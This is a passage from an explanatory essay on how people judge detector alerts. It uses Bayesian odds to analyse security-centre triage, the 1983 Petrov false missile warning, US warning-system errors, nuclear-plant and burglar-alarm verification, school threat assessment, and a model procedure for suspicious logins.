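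Their explanation is that most of the supposed false alarms are the benign triggers described earlier. An analyst can find such alerts a nuisance without thinking the tool is inaccurate. The survey gives this some support, since respondents were almost evenly split on whether current detectors are inadequate at detecting attacks (six agreed, seven disagreed and seven were neutral). Differences between the centres could explain the split equally well. Among ten practitioners who estimated how many of their alerts were legitimate, one said 1 in 100 and another said 50 in 200. Both studies record what practitioners think of their alerts, so neither establishes how often they judge them correctly.

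The evidence on fatigue has the same limitation. "Alert fatigue" can mean tiredness from a long shift, boredom with repetitive work or a learned indifference to alarms, and the remedies differ. A rest might cure tiredness but would not restore trust in a detector that is usually wrong. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that tedious validation leads to burnout and eventually to desensitisation, but they did not measure accuracy over a shift. Roden cites laboratory work by Bliss and Dunn (2000) in which people responded to alarms less often, more slowly and less accurately as the number of alarms and the share of false ones increased. In the login experiment, participants decided faster as the session went on. Layman and Roden could not tell whether the participants were learning or getting tired, and a task of less than 20 minutes is weak evidence about the eighth hour of a shift.

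### Figures for professional analysts

The figures quoted earlier for experienced analysts, 85–90% of genuine alerts recognised and 70–80% of false alarms rejected, are weakly supported. *SIR-Bench* attributes them to "SOC operational data" (records from security operations centres) but does not give the number of analysts, the sample of alerts or the method used to establish which alerts were genuine. A centre rarely learns about attacks it dismissed, so unless someone re-examines the dismissed alerts, the hit rate calculated from its records will be too high.

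The range is plausible. It corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.6 to 2.1, which is higher than the students' 1.2 to 1.4 but below the 2.32 assumed in the example of the million sessions. The paper that reports the range uses it as a baseline for an AI agent that recognised 97.1% of genuine alerts and rejected 73.4% of false alarms on 794 simulated cases. The analysts' figures do not come from those cases, so the comparison cannot establish that the agent is better. About 40% of the simulated alerts were false, whereas analysts at work may face 90% or more, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that a person's hit rate would differ between the two settings. To measure its own reviewers' accuracy, an organisation would need to place alerts with known answers among the real ones.

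## Finding evidence that does not come from the detector

A reviewer who is unsure about an alert can study it longer or look for other evidence. Longer study helps if the screen shows something the reviewer has not yet taken in, as it did for the students who paid for a second look at a blurred grid. But an analyst who reads "Moscow" in a login record for the third time learns nothing new, because the detector already used that entry to raise the alert.

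New information has to come from something that would probably look different if the alert were false. A field that the detector ignored may be enough, such as whether the user was on a VPN. Otherwise the reviewer can check a sensor that works on another principle, send someone to the scene or phone the account's owner. The reviewer can also look for other things that would happen if the event were real. For example, a thief who breaks into a mailbox will probably do something with the mail, and a missile in flight will eventually appear on radar.

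### How far a finding should change the reviewer's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that an alert is genuine divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the alert is genuine, divided by its probability if the alert is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

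In the example of the million sessions, the odds before any review are 9 to 1,000. Suppose the reviewer phones the account's owner and asks, "Did you log in at five past two?" The reviewer should ask about the login, not about Moscow, because an owner whom the software placed in the wrong city would truthfully deny being there. If the owner denies the login, the reviewer checks whether the session set up a rule forwarding all mail to an outside address. The probabilities of each finding in the table are invented.

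| Finding | Probability if genuine | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the alert is genuine, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record still lists Moscow | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.9% |
| The owner confirms the login | 5% | 98% | 0.05 | 0.05% |
| The owner denies the login | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 30% |
| The owner denies it, and there is a new forwarding rule | 40% | 1% | 40 | 94% |
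| The owner denies it, and there is no forwarding rule | 60% | 99% | 0.61 | 21% |

A denial changes the odds to 9 × 47.5 = 427.5 to 1,000, or 30%, and the last two rows start from that figure. Finding the forwarding rule makes theft almost certain, but not finding it lowers the probability only a little, because in this example most thieves don't create one. A missing trace is strong evidence against an event only if the event would almost certainly have left it.

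The percentages in the last two rows must be for cases where the owner has already denied the login. If forgetful owners tend to deny their own logins and forget their own forwarding rules, 1% is too low and the two findings together are weaker evidence than they appear in the table.

A second sensor also helps less if it shares the first one's mistakes. According to an older guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), combining sensors may raise the probability of detection and lower the false alarm rate. Suppose the service in the example makes its detector more sensitive, so that it flags 98% of dangerous sessions and 1% of harmless ones. It then adds a second detector with the same rates and raises an alert only when both fire. If the two make mistakes independently, together they catch 96% of dangerous sessions and produce about 100 false alarms a day, compared with 90% and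 1,000 for the original detector. But if a tenth of one detector's false alarms also set off the other, the pair produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, as many as the original detector.

### The Soviet missile warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, saw the word "launch" on a large red screen. Within minutes, the system was reporting five missiles from the United States and rating the warning's reliability as "highest". Petrov later described the night in interviews with the Associated Press and the BBC's Russian Service. The Los Angeles Times published the first interview as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*, and the BBC based *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) on the second.

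Petrov began by checking the other satellites of the same type, according to a study of nuclear close calls by Chatham House, a research institute in London. Their readings matched the warning. This was weak evidence, because whatever caused an error in one satellite, or in the computer that interpreted its data, could affect the other readings too. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for a launch. Petrov also looked for visual confirmation, but bad weather made that impossible.

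He learned more from the small number of missiles. He assumed that an American first strike would involve many more than five, from more than one base. That was a strong argument against a deliberate, all-out attack, but a much weaker one against an accidental or unauthorised launch, which might well involve a few missiles from a single base.

Ground radar had not confirmed the launch, and Petrov trusted radar more than the satellites. But according to the Los Angeles Times article, the radar could detect missiles only well after launch. In the first minutes it would have shown nothing whether or not missiles had been launched, so the lack of a radar detection had a likelihood ratio close to 1. It became evidence against an attack only once real missiles would have come into view.

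Petrov also had reasons to distrust the system itself. The Soviet military had rushed it into service, and according to Chatham House, 12 of its satellites had already failed. He had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. These problems made a false alarm more likely and so reduced the weight of the warning, though they didn't show what was happening that night. Even the "highest" rating made him suspicious. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that this one could have passed them all under the conditions that night.

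Petrov decided that the alarm was false, but in both interviews he later put the odds at 50–50. An officer who thinks an attack is as likely as not should certainly tell his superiors, although those odds are far too low to justify launching missiles. Twenty-three minutes later, the explosions he expected from a real strike had not happened, and that finally convinced him. By then it was too late for this evidence to help anyone decide how to respond.

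### What Petrov reported and what could have followed

The BBC article first says that Petrov decided not to report the launches to his superiors, which it calls a breach of his instructions, but later says that he phoned the duty officer at army headquarters to report a malfunction. According to the Associated Press interview, he told his commander that the system was giving false information. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, also holds that Petrov reported the alarm up the chain of command as false. These accounts are consistent if Petrov reported a false alarm instead of an attack.

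He may still have departed from his instructions in reaching that judgement. According to the BBC, the protocol required the duty officer to base his decision on the computer readouts, with the radar operators as a support service. His superiors reprimanded him, but for mistakes in the logbook.

Petrov may have been unable to keep the warning from his superiors. Chatham House describes a disagreement over whether the system sent its warnings straight to them. Podvig thinks it did, particularly when it detected more than one launch. At least three command centres stood above Petrov's: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that someone at one of them would have recognised the alarm as false.

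Podvig argues that the Soviet Union would not have launched missiles even if they had all believed the warning. It had organised its forces to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. A warning could lead the General Staff to issue a "preliminary command", which would make the forces ready to retaliate, but they could not launch until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general quoted in the Los Angeles Times article, also plays down the decision, although he thinks the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation. The two experts disagree about what a launch required, but both think satellite data alone would not have been enough.

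The BBC, by contrast, calls retaliation "almost certain" in the political climate of 1983. Relations were very bad that month, after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Podvig and Dvorkin have the stronger case because they base it on how the Soviet command worked, though it rests on plans and not on what frightened leaders would have done. Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. At most, the evidence shows that Petrov kept a false confirmation out of a process that still had several checks left.

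### What one correct decision can show

Petrov's decision shows that a person can reject a false alarm that a computer rates as certain, within minutes and under extreme pressure. But it is almost no evidence of how often people in his position would do so. Even an officer who judged such alarms correctly only one time in 20 could have been right on that one occasion.

The episode also tests only how an officer handles a false alarm. An officer who dismissed every warning unread would have done just as well that night, but would also have dismissed a real attack. No real attack has occurred, so nobody can calculate a hit rate for missile-warning crews from experience.

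Petrov thought his colleagues would have confirmed the attack. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others had learned to give and obey orders. Chatham House adds that he was on shift only because a colleague was ill. His opinion of the others is untested, but if he was right, the outcome depended on who was on shift. That would be an argument against relying on a lone reviewer, even though this is the best-known case of one succeeding.

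### The American false warnings of 1979 and 1980

American officers had a set procedure for comparing evidence. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes a system built around satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars, which track the missile. Four command posts shared the information: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (which controlled the bombers), the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's alternate post in Maryland. When the data were ambiguous, the posts held a conference, which could move up through three levels.

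| Conference | What happens | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | The command posts compare data, and NORAD's commander judges whether there is a threat | 3,703 routine, 147 about possible threats to North America |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers join, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and order first steps to protect the forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel join, including the President | None, then or earlier |

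About one in 37 possible threats therefore reached the second level. *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor of the US Congress, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980.

On 9 November 1979, test data entered NORAD's live computers by mistake and set off a warning of a mass attack. A test scenario is hard to recognise from its content because its designers want it to resemble an attack. Checking the sensors is more reliable, since they would have detected no attack. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate facility at a cost of $16 million.

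The warning of 3 June 1980 was less convincing. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later showed more. Officers there phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon afterwards the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines. NORAD constantly sent the other posts test messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

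According to Hart and Goldwater, staff at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence a real attack would produce, and the data differed from post to post. When NORAD's engineers reproduced the fault on 6 June to find its source, the bomber crews started their engines again.

The comparison was possible because the satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to all four posts as well as through NORAD. A fault in NORAD's equipment could affect only the data that passed through it, but if a sensor itself is wrong, both routes carry the same mistake. In October 1979, a radar picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit and reported a missile launch. Comparing two displays of that radar's data would not have exposed the error. Checking the satellite data could have, because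 the satellites detect burning motors and a falling rocket body has none.

Until the June warnings, Strategic Air Command's duty officer was under orders to alert the bombers and tankers at any indication of an attack. After the warnings, the command instructed the officer, under most conditions, to compare the data coming directly from the sensors with the data from NORAD. An easy, reversible step can still have a low escalation threshold. Hart and Goldwater defended the order to start the engines because bombers have only minutes to escape and the crews could switch the engines off again.

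On 3 June, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference mainly to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level automatically started other preparations, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

Hart and Goldwater rejected the suggestion that the country had been close to launching a nuclear war. GAO judged that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". Both can be right, since a rival could have noticed the American preparations and reacted to them. The senators worried instead about whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. The American warnings on record, like the one Petrov judged, were all false, so they cannot show whether the officers could have done so.

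### Checking alarms at nuclear plants

Weather and other disturbances can set off the perimeter sensors at American nuclear power plants, so staff routinely have to check each alarm against other evidence to find out whether it is genuine. The NRC's *Intrusion Alarm Assessment* lists the usual methods: viewing the area by camera, looking from a guard tower or sending a security officer to the spot. Guards also use the check to learn how many intruders there are, where they are and what weapons they carry.

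The eCFR regulation *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* obliges each plant to assess every alarm by procedures it has set in advance. Alarms and video must appear in at least two continuously staffed alarm stations, whose operators may have no other duties that interfere with this work. The video must include a live picture and recordings from before and after each alarm. Operators must record the cause of every alarm and their response, and those in both stations must know the outcome.

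*Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a technical report for the NRC, describes how equipment can help operators identify the cause of an alarm. In most high-security systems, the alarm should reach the operator within one or two seconds of the sensor's activation. One monitor then shows the live scene while another repeats a recording, ideally covering about five seconds on either side of the alarm, because an animal or a person may have left the picture by the time the operator looks up. Once the operator has identified the cause, the system can log it with the alarm, and the plant can count false alarms for each section of the perimeter. The plant can then estimate its false-alarm share, although the estimate's accuracy depends on how well operators judge the causes.

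A camera works differently from a fence sensor or an infrared beam, but its evidence is not fully independent of theirs. Thick fog can disturb the beam and also hide whatever is behind it. The eCFR rule removes some shared causes of failure by setting a minimum level of lighting and requiring backup power for the detection and video equipment at the perimeter. When the picture shows nothing because of fog, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so an officer has to go and look. Intruders may also try to defeat the camera check, for example with camouflage.

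These requirements may change. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes revising the security regulations, and the NRC says in its announcement that it aims to replace prescriptive requirements with a "performance-based framework".

American rules require holders of some radioactive material to check it even when no alarm has sounded. According to the text published by FindLaw, holders must immediately assess every unauthorised entry to a security zone. Holders of what the rules call category 2 quantities must also verify every week, by physical inspection, tamper-indicating devices or other means, that the material is still there. Counting the containers can reveal a theft that set off no alarm.

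## Writing the evaluation procedure

A reviewer can resolve an alert about an account by phoning its owner, but a reviewer with a full queue needs to know which alerts to call about, what answer is good enough, and what to do if nobody picks up. A written procedure sets these rules in advance, when nobody is in a hurry. Procedures differ mainly in how much of the decision they leave to the reviewer.

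### Five forms of procedure

A checklist sets out what a reviewer must look at but leaves the verdict open. It suits people who know the work but may forget a step under pressure. The Monitoring Association, an American trade body for companies that monitor burglar alarms, gives operators a list to use when phoning the police, which includes any weapons seen and whether the owner is on the way. The order of items also matters. Participants in the login experiment seem to have missed the line about travellers' phones, which would have been harder to overlook next to the playbook's table of travel times.

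A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer determines the next question. It works well when a few questions separate most cases. *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)* (Cornell, 2019) describes guidelines of this kind, which Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia developed in 2001 for schools to use when a student makes a threat. The team classifies the threat as "transient" if it is, for example, a joke or a burst of anger that the student soon takes back, or "substantive" if the student seems to intend harm. Only substantive threats lead to protective measures. The weakness of a decision tree is that a wrong answer to an early question puts the whole case on the wrong branch.

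A point score gives each finding a number and lets the total decide. Bayes' rule shows where the numbers could come from. Multiplying likelihood ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so ten times the base-10 logarithm of each ratio, rounded, makes a convenient number of points. The invented figures for the stolen password would give this score card:

| Finding | Odds or likelihood ratio | Points |
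|---|---|---|
| Starting value for every alert | 9 to 1,000 | −20 |
| The owner confirms the login | 0.05 | −13 |
| The owner denies the login | 47.5 | +17 |
| After a denial, there is a new forwarding rule | 40 | +16 |
| After a denial, there is no forwarding rule | 0.61 | −2 |

A total of 0 means even odds. The owner's denial alone brings the total to −3, and a new forwarding rule raises it to +13, which means a probability of theft of about 95%. An organisation that locks accounts only when theft is more likely than not would wait until it found the forwarding rule. Scores suit frequent alerts whose outcomes eventually become known, because estimating the ratios takes many settled cases. Reviewers using scores can easily add points that don't belong together. The 16 points for a forwarding rule apply only after a denial, so a reviewer who could not reach the owner should not use them.

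A graded evidence scale sorts alerts into levels by the kind of evidence that supports them. It is useful when reviewers pass alerts to someone outside, such as a police dispatcher, who has to rank reports from many senders.

In structured judgement, the reviewer rates a fixed list of factors and then decides without a formula. This suits rare and varied cases, such as threats against a public figure, where too few have been settled to calculate a weight for each factor. The list makes it harder to forget a factor, but two reviewers who give identical ratings can still reach different decisions.

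### AVS-01, a graded scale for burglar alarms

American police need a way to rank burglar alarms because 94–98% of them are false, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Problem of False Burglar Alarms*. Police answered about 36 million alarms in 2002, and a false one typically took two officers 20 minutes.

The alarm industry has a standard called AVS-01, which monitoring centres use to tell the police how much they know about an alarm. The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* defines the standard's five levels in one line each. A draft of the 2024 revision, The Monitoring Association's *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard* (2024), gives the evidence and steps for assigning them.

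| Level | Meaning | Examples of evidence | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No call to the police | An authorised person cancels the alarm or explains it by phone; video shows no threat | Closes the alarm |
| 1 | A call with little or no further information | Only the sensor's signal | Phones the customer's contacts, then calls the police unless someone clears the alarm |
| 2 | Someone is there, or very probably there, with unknown intent | An unidentified person on video; an eyewitness; a mobile phone detected inside | Phones the contacts, then calls the police unless someone clears the alarm |
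| 3 | Threat to property | Broken glass; a forced door; an obvious crime in progress | Phones the contacts first, or calls the police at once where local rules allow it |
| 4 | Threat to life | Gunfire; a fight; someone threatening with a weapon | Calls the police at once |

Every burglar alarm starts at Level 1. The operator, sometimes with the help of software, looks for signs of a person on the premises. If there are any, the operator then looks for an immediate threat to property or life. If the operator learns nothing more, the alarm stays at Level 1 and the operator calls the police. Customers cannot raise the level through their own instructions, although public safety authorities may change the process. An operator who learns after the call that there is no emergency must try to cancel the police response.

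The levels combine the probability that someone is inside with the harm at stake. Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 mostly raises the probability, whereas moving from Level 3 to Level 4 mostly raises the harm. That is reasonable for a dispatcher, who cares about both and needs a single ranking. But the levels depend on what a camera or microphone picks up, so an unidentified cleaner is a Level 2 alarm, while a burglar who stays out of the camera's view is a Level 1.

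Monitoring centres must keep the evidence behind each change of level for at least 12 months. At least every 90 days, they check a random sample of their alarms, normally 10%, but no fewer than 50 and no more than 200. If fewer than 80% of the records are complete, or operators assigned the right level in fewer than 80% of cases, the centre must find the cause and correct it. The "right" level is the one that fits the information the operator had at the time, so the audit tests whether operators apply the scale consistently. It does not test whether Level 3 alarms are burglaries more often than Level 1 alarms, which is what a police dispatcher would most like to know.

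### What a call to a second number achieves

An operator with no camera must get independent evidence by telephone. In "enhanced call verification", the operator tries at least two numbers, such as the owner's home and mobile phones, before calling the police. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms*, places that adopted this rule saw 25–40% fewer false alarm calls to the police.

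Reports from individual cities fall within that range. Security Sales & Integration's *Seattle ECV Policy Cuts False Alarm Dispatches by 26%* reports this drop, but at the same time the city began requiring alarm companies and users to be licensed and registered, which may account for part of it. A company in St. Louis told Security Systems News that false dispatches fell by 30% across about 3,500 accounts. The trade magazine SDM reports an industry estimate of 30–50%. All of these are before-and-after comparisons, and several come from companies with an interest in a good result.

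One reason the second call doesn't achieve more is that, by default, the alarm stays at Level 1 and the police come if nobody answers either phone. Even an owner who answers may be out of town and not know whether someone has broken in.

Under a policy called "verified response", police in some cities ignore a burglar alarm until a video link or someone at the scene, usually a private guard, has confirmed a break-in. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that alarm calls typically drop by about 90% in these cities. Salt Lake City, which adopted the policy in 2000, gained the equivalent of five full-time officers and answered other calls faster. The policy exempts alarms that a person sets off deliberately, such as a bank clerk's panic button, because waiting for confirmation would be unrealistic.

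As a rough comparison of the two policies, suppose 100 alarms would reach the police without screening and 4 are genuine. If a second call removes 30% of the false ones, the police receive 71 calls, of which 5.6% are genuine. If verified response removes 90% of all calls, the police receive 10, of which at most 40% are genuine. Both percentages assume that every genuine alarm still gets through. The reports count the calls police no longer receive but not the burglaries they reach late or never attend, so we cannot calculate from them how either policy affects the hit rate.

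The kind of confirmation also matters. When operators listened to live sound from the building before calling the police, 80% of their calls in London and 96% in Fremont, California, were false. Edmonton's police chose a rule between the two policies after finding in 2016 that 96% of reported intrusion alarms were false. The conditions in the Edmonton Police Service's *Enhanced Call Verification* include signals from both an outer door or window and an indoor motion sensor, and an attempt to contact all keyholders.

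Operators can also call the police first and cancel later, but this saves less. In Montgomery County, Maryland, alarm companies cancelled 24% of their requests. This spared officers some unnecessary trips, but dispatchers had to handle an extra call for each cancellation. An evaluation in Memphis found no measurable effect on the number of false alarms that police attended.

Some newer detectors call the emergency services without a human check. Chiaramonte (2026), in *Automation With Intelligence*, writes that one American county received more than 200 automatic notifications of car crashes in less than a year, and that responders verified only 10 as emergencies. He sits on the board of an industry group that promotes verified alarms, and he recommends AVS-01 as a way to put a trained operator back between the detector and the emergency services.

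### Consistency, accuracy and harm

A procedure can make reviewers agree with each other more often, make them right more often, or reduce the harm that follows from their decisions. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. For example, if a company told its analysts to escalate every foreign login, they would always agree with each other but would be wrong about nearly every traveller.

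The best evidence on harm comes from schools. Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012) randomly assigned 40 schools to use the guidelines that separate transient from substantive threats or to keep their usual discipline, and followed 201 students who had made threats. Students in schools that used the guidelines were more likely to receive counselling and a meeting with their parents. *Student Threat Assessment* (2013), which reanalyses the trial and describes the control schools' approach as "zero tolerance", reports that these students were also less likely to receive a long suspension (odds ratio 0.35).

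The University of Virginia summarises this as the control students being "almost three times more likely" to be suspended for more than ten days. That is true of the odds (1/0.35 is 2.9), but the ratio of probabilities is smaller when suspensions are common. For example, if 30% of control students had been suspended, an odds ratio of 0.35 would mean 13% in the other group, so the control students' risk would be 2.3 times as high.

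The effect is still large, and chance differences between the schools are less of a worry than in an ordinary comparison. Cornell told the University of Virginia's news service that, to his knowledge, this was the first randomised trial of threat assessment of any kind. The trial is limited because Cornell helped to develop the guidelines he was testing. It also measured how schools treated the students, not whether the teams had judged the threats correctly, so a school that stopped suspending anyone would also have scored well.

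The content of the procedure seems to matter more than whether a school has one. In *A Retrospective Study of School Safety Conditions in High Schools*, Cornell, Sheras and colleagues compared 95 Virginia high schools that used the guidelines, 131 that used other procedures, mostly ones they had developed themselves, and 54 that had no threat assessment. Schools using the guidelines averaged 10 long suspensions, while each of the other two groups averaged about 15. The study accounted for differences in school size, poverty, local crime and security measures, but it was not an experiment. Results from elsewhere are mixed. In *BTAM*, a review of what happens to students after a threat assessment, Daviess (2026) cites a survey of 121 Californian high schools in which greater use of threat assessment did not reduce suspensions.

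Daviess also cites two large studies that bear on accuracy, in which about 10% of assessed students went on to attempt violence. The rate was 7–8% after threats that teams classified as transient, 22–33% after serious ones and 29–30% after very serious ones. The teams evidently detected real differences in risk. These may be larger than the rates show, since schools watch and help the students they consider dangerous and so prevent some attacks.

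Students attempted violence in 7–8% of the cases classed as transient and more than 20% of those in the other classes, so an overall rate near 10% requires far more transient cases than serious ones. If those classes cover all the cases, more than half of the attempts came from students whose threats the teams had called transient, contrary to Daviess's conclusion that the teams had correctly identified most of the students who attempted violence as substantive threats. The classification raises the predictive value of an escalated case, but its hit rate is probably below 50%. Most of these attempts were far less serious than a school shooting. In one of the studies, covering 166 schools, students attempted violence in 234 cases. Someone stopped 57 of the attempts, and of the 177 that went ahead, 102 caused no injury, 68 caused minor injuries and 7 caused serious ones.

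The standard source on accuracy more broadly is *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, such as a diagnosis or a student's success in training. Each study compared professionals' predictions with those of a fixed rule or formula for the same outcomes. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were clearly better in 33–47% of the studies, the professionals were clearly better in 6–16%, and the two were about equal in the rest. Professionals with more experience had no visible advantage over the rules.

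A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same inputs. But Grove and colleagues tested rules that replaced the person's final judgement. A reviewer who follows a checklist still makes that judgement, so the results support a point score much more directly than they support a checklist or structured judgement. Building a good rule also requires past cases with known outcomes, which missile-warning crews don't have and security teams often lack.

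The login experiment cannot fill this gap because all of its participants had the same playbook. Their accuracy of about 75% shows how well people judged with it. Measuring the playbook's effect would have required a second group that judged the same alerts without it.

### Objections to written procedures

One objection to written procedures is that no author can foresee every case. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) examined this in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, a study for the NRC of nuclear plant crews, who follow highly detailed emergency procedures. The researchers filmed crews from two plants handling two difficult emergencies in 38 training simulator runs. One was a leak of reactor coolant into a connected system, and the other was a loss of the equipment that carries heat away from the reactor. In a number of cases,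 the procedures did not fully cover the situation, and crews coped because they worked out for themselves what was happening and planned ahead.

Roth and colleagues' study shows that crews need to understand the plant as well as the steps. They chose hard scenarios, so the study does not show how often procedures fall short in ordinary work. Every crew had procedures, so the results do not support abandoning them. For alert review, it is sensible to let the reviewer escalate any alert that looks wrong, even if the procedure would dismiss it, and to require a sentence of explanation. Dismissing an alert that the procedure would escalate should be harder, because nobody may ever discover a mistaken dismissal.

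A procedure that fits the cases its author knew can also go out of date. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, had software write and revise rules for an AI agent that sorts a company's security alerts. They accepted a set of rules only if it caught every threat in 100 past alerts of the same type. On 150 later alerts, the rules still caught every threat for three of the four types, but only 81% for the fourth. The test used an AI agent, not human reviewers, and its results were scored against the decisions of the company's own analysts. But rules written for people go out of date for the same reasons. An address that once indicated an attack, for instance, may become harmless once the company has blocked it. Chen and colleagues propose checking samples of the alerts the agent has closed and rewriting the rules when a missed threat turns up. If no set of rules passes the test, the alerts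 go to human analysts.

Another objection is that people will fill in the form instead of thinking. Daviess recounts a 2013 case in which a high school student in Denver killed another student and himself after a threat assessment team had rated him a "low-level risk". The team had carried out an assessment and written a safety plan, but the assessment left out some of the available information about his history of threats, and the plan did not include enough follow-up.

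One remedy is to ask for evidence instead of a tick. The next person learns very little from "Owner contacted: yes", but can check "Owner denied the 14:05 login, by phone, at 14:31" and judge what it is worth. AVS-01 similarly requires centres to keep the video clip, or a description of what the operator saw, with the decision. Its audit then catches complete records that don't support the level. These measures take time, and a manager who counts closed tickets will still encourage box-ticking whatever the form requires.

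Security analysts also complain that procedures turn them into robots. This matters for the quality of the work as well as their comfort, since bored analysts leave and take their knowledge of the network with them. Bridges, Iannacone and colleagues (2018), in *How do information security workers use host data?*, summarise research by Sundaramurthy and colleagues, who used anthropological methods to study security centres, shadowing the staff and working in the same jobs themselves. The analysts they met wanted to keep learning as threats changed, but were under constant pressure to prove their worth to management through metrics and reports. The researchers also found that analysts soon abandoned a tool that automated repetitive tasks if nobody kept adapting it to their work.

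It would probably help to have software do the mechanical steps, such as looking up travel times, while people handle the unusual cases, and to let analysts rewrite the procedure when they find a flaw in it. Neither change will satisfy an analyst who dislikes rules in general. But the procedure deliberately limits some of their freedom, because a customer's chance of a correct decision shouldn't depend on who is on shift.

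### Two failures outside the reviewer's judgement

In October 2025, an AI system that scans school camera footage for guns raised an alert about a student who had been holding a bag of crisps at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to news reports of the principal's letter to families, the district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming there was no weapon. The principal, reportedly unaware of the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Armed officers arrived and handcuffed the student.

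If that account is right, the reviewers correctly dismissed the alert, but the principal had also received it and acted as though nobody had checked it. Procedures tend to describe in detail whom to call about a genuine alert but require nothing further after a dismissal. Anyone who has already received the alert needs to be told that it was false, quickly enough to stop what they are doing. Posting the cancellation in a system they may not be looking at is not enough. The sender should ask them to confirm that they have read it, and anyone already in contact with the police must pass it on.

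The second failure occurred in a game. LessWrong, an online forum whose members discuss reasoning and AI, marks the anniversary of Petrov's decision each year. *The 2024 Petrov Day Scenario* (2024) gives the rules for that year's exercise. Two teams of five generals could launch imaginary nuclear missiles at each other, and more than 300 members of the forum stood to lose access to its front page for 48 hours if both sides fired. Each team had a duty officer, who saw a count of incoming missiles every hour and had to report either "all clear" or "incoming nukes". The faulty sensors always showed some missiles, and tended to show more if an attack was under way.

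During one reporting period, a software fault took the whole site down. One officer sent the organisers a rule instead of a report. They were to report an attack if the program drew a number above a certain value. An organiser later checked the numbers the program could have drawn and estimated that the rule had about a 40% chance of producing a false report of an attack. The organisers, unaware of the message, had already decided not to count that period, and the generals never received a false warning from it.

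The officer had picked a cut-off without knowing how often the sensor readings would exceed it when nothing was happening. Suppose there was a 5% chance of a real attack in that hour, and that a real attack would always have pushed the readings above the cut-off. With a 40% false-escalation rate, a report of an attack would have been right only 12% of the time (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40)). For half of such reports to be right, the false-escalation rate would have had to be about 5%. The rule also relied on a single unreliable number and ignored the messages between the two teams, which officers could read as separate evidence of whether anyone was likely to attack.

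The scoring did not encourage the right threshold either. An officer gained 200 forum points for a correct report and lost 300 for a wrong one, whether the report was of an attack or "all clear". An officer who wanted points should therefore have reported an attack whenever one was more likely than not. That threshold would make sense only if a false report of an attack did as much harm as a missed attack, but a false report could have led the generals to fire at a side that had done nothing. Both officers correctly reported "all clear" in every period that counted, but dismissing every warning unread would have produced the same result, as it would have in Petrov's case.

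### A one-page model procedure

The procedure below is for the impossible-travel alert. It combines a short decision tree with a free choice to escalate, and its other parts draw on the successes and failures above. Nobody has tested it as a whole. The times are examples, and an organisation would set its own based on how fast harm can occur, as OpenAI has done with a 30-minute rule for alerts about its AI systems.

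An alert is genuine if someone other than the owner has used the account. If the owner logged in through a VPN, the alert is a false alarm.

**Escalate** to the senior analyst if theft seems at least 1% likely. **Lock** the account only if theft is more likely than not.

| Question, in this order | Evidence required | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Could the account do serious damage within the next 20 minutes? | Its access rights, such as making payments or managing other accounts | If yes, end the session, tell the senior analyst and continue. If no, continue. |
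| 2. Does the record explain the login? | An entry that accounts for both places, such as a company VPN or a phone that connects through its home country | If yes, go to question 4. If no, go to question 3. |
| 3. Did the owner log in at that time? | The owner's answer by phone, using a number on file before the alert, then a second number. Ask about the time and not the city. | If the owner denies it, escalate. If the owner confirms it, go to question 4. If nobody answers, use the default. |
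| 4. Does anything else look wrong? | Changes since the login, such as a new forwarding rule or password | If yes, escalate. If no, dismiss. |

**Deadline:** 20 minutes after the alert appears.

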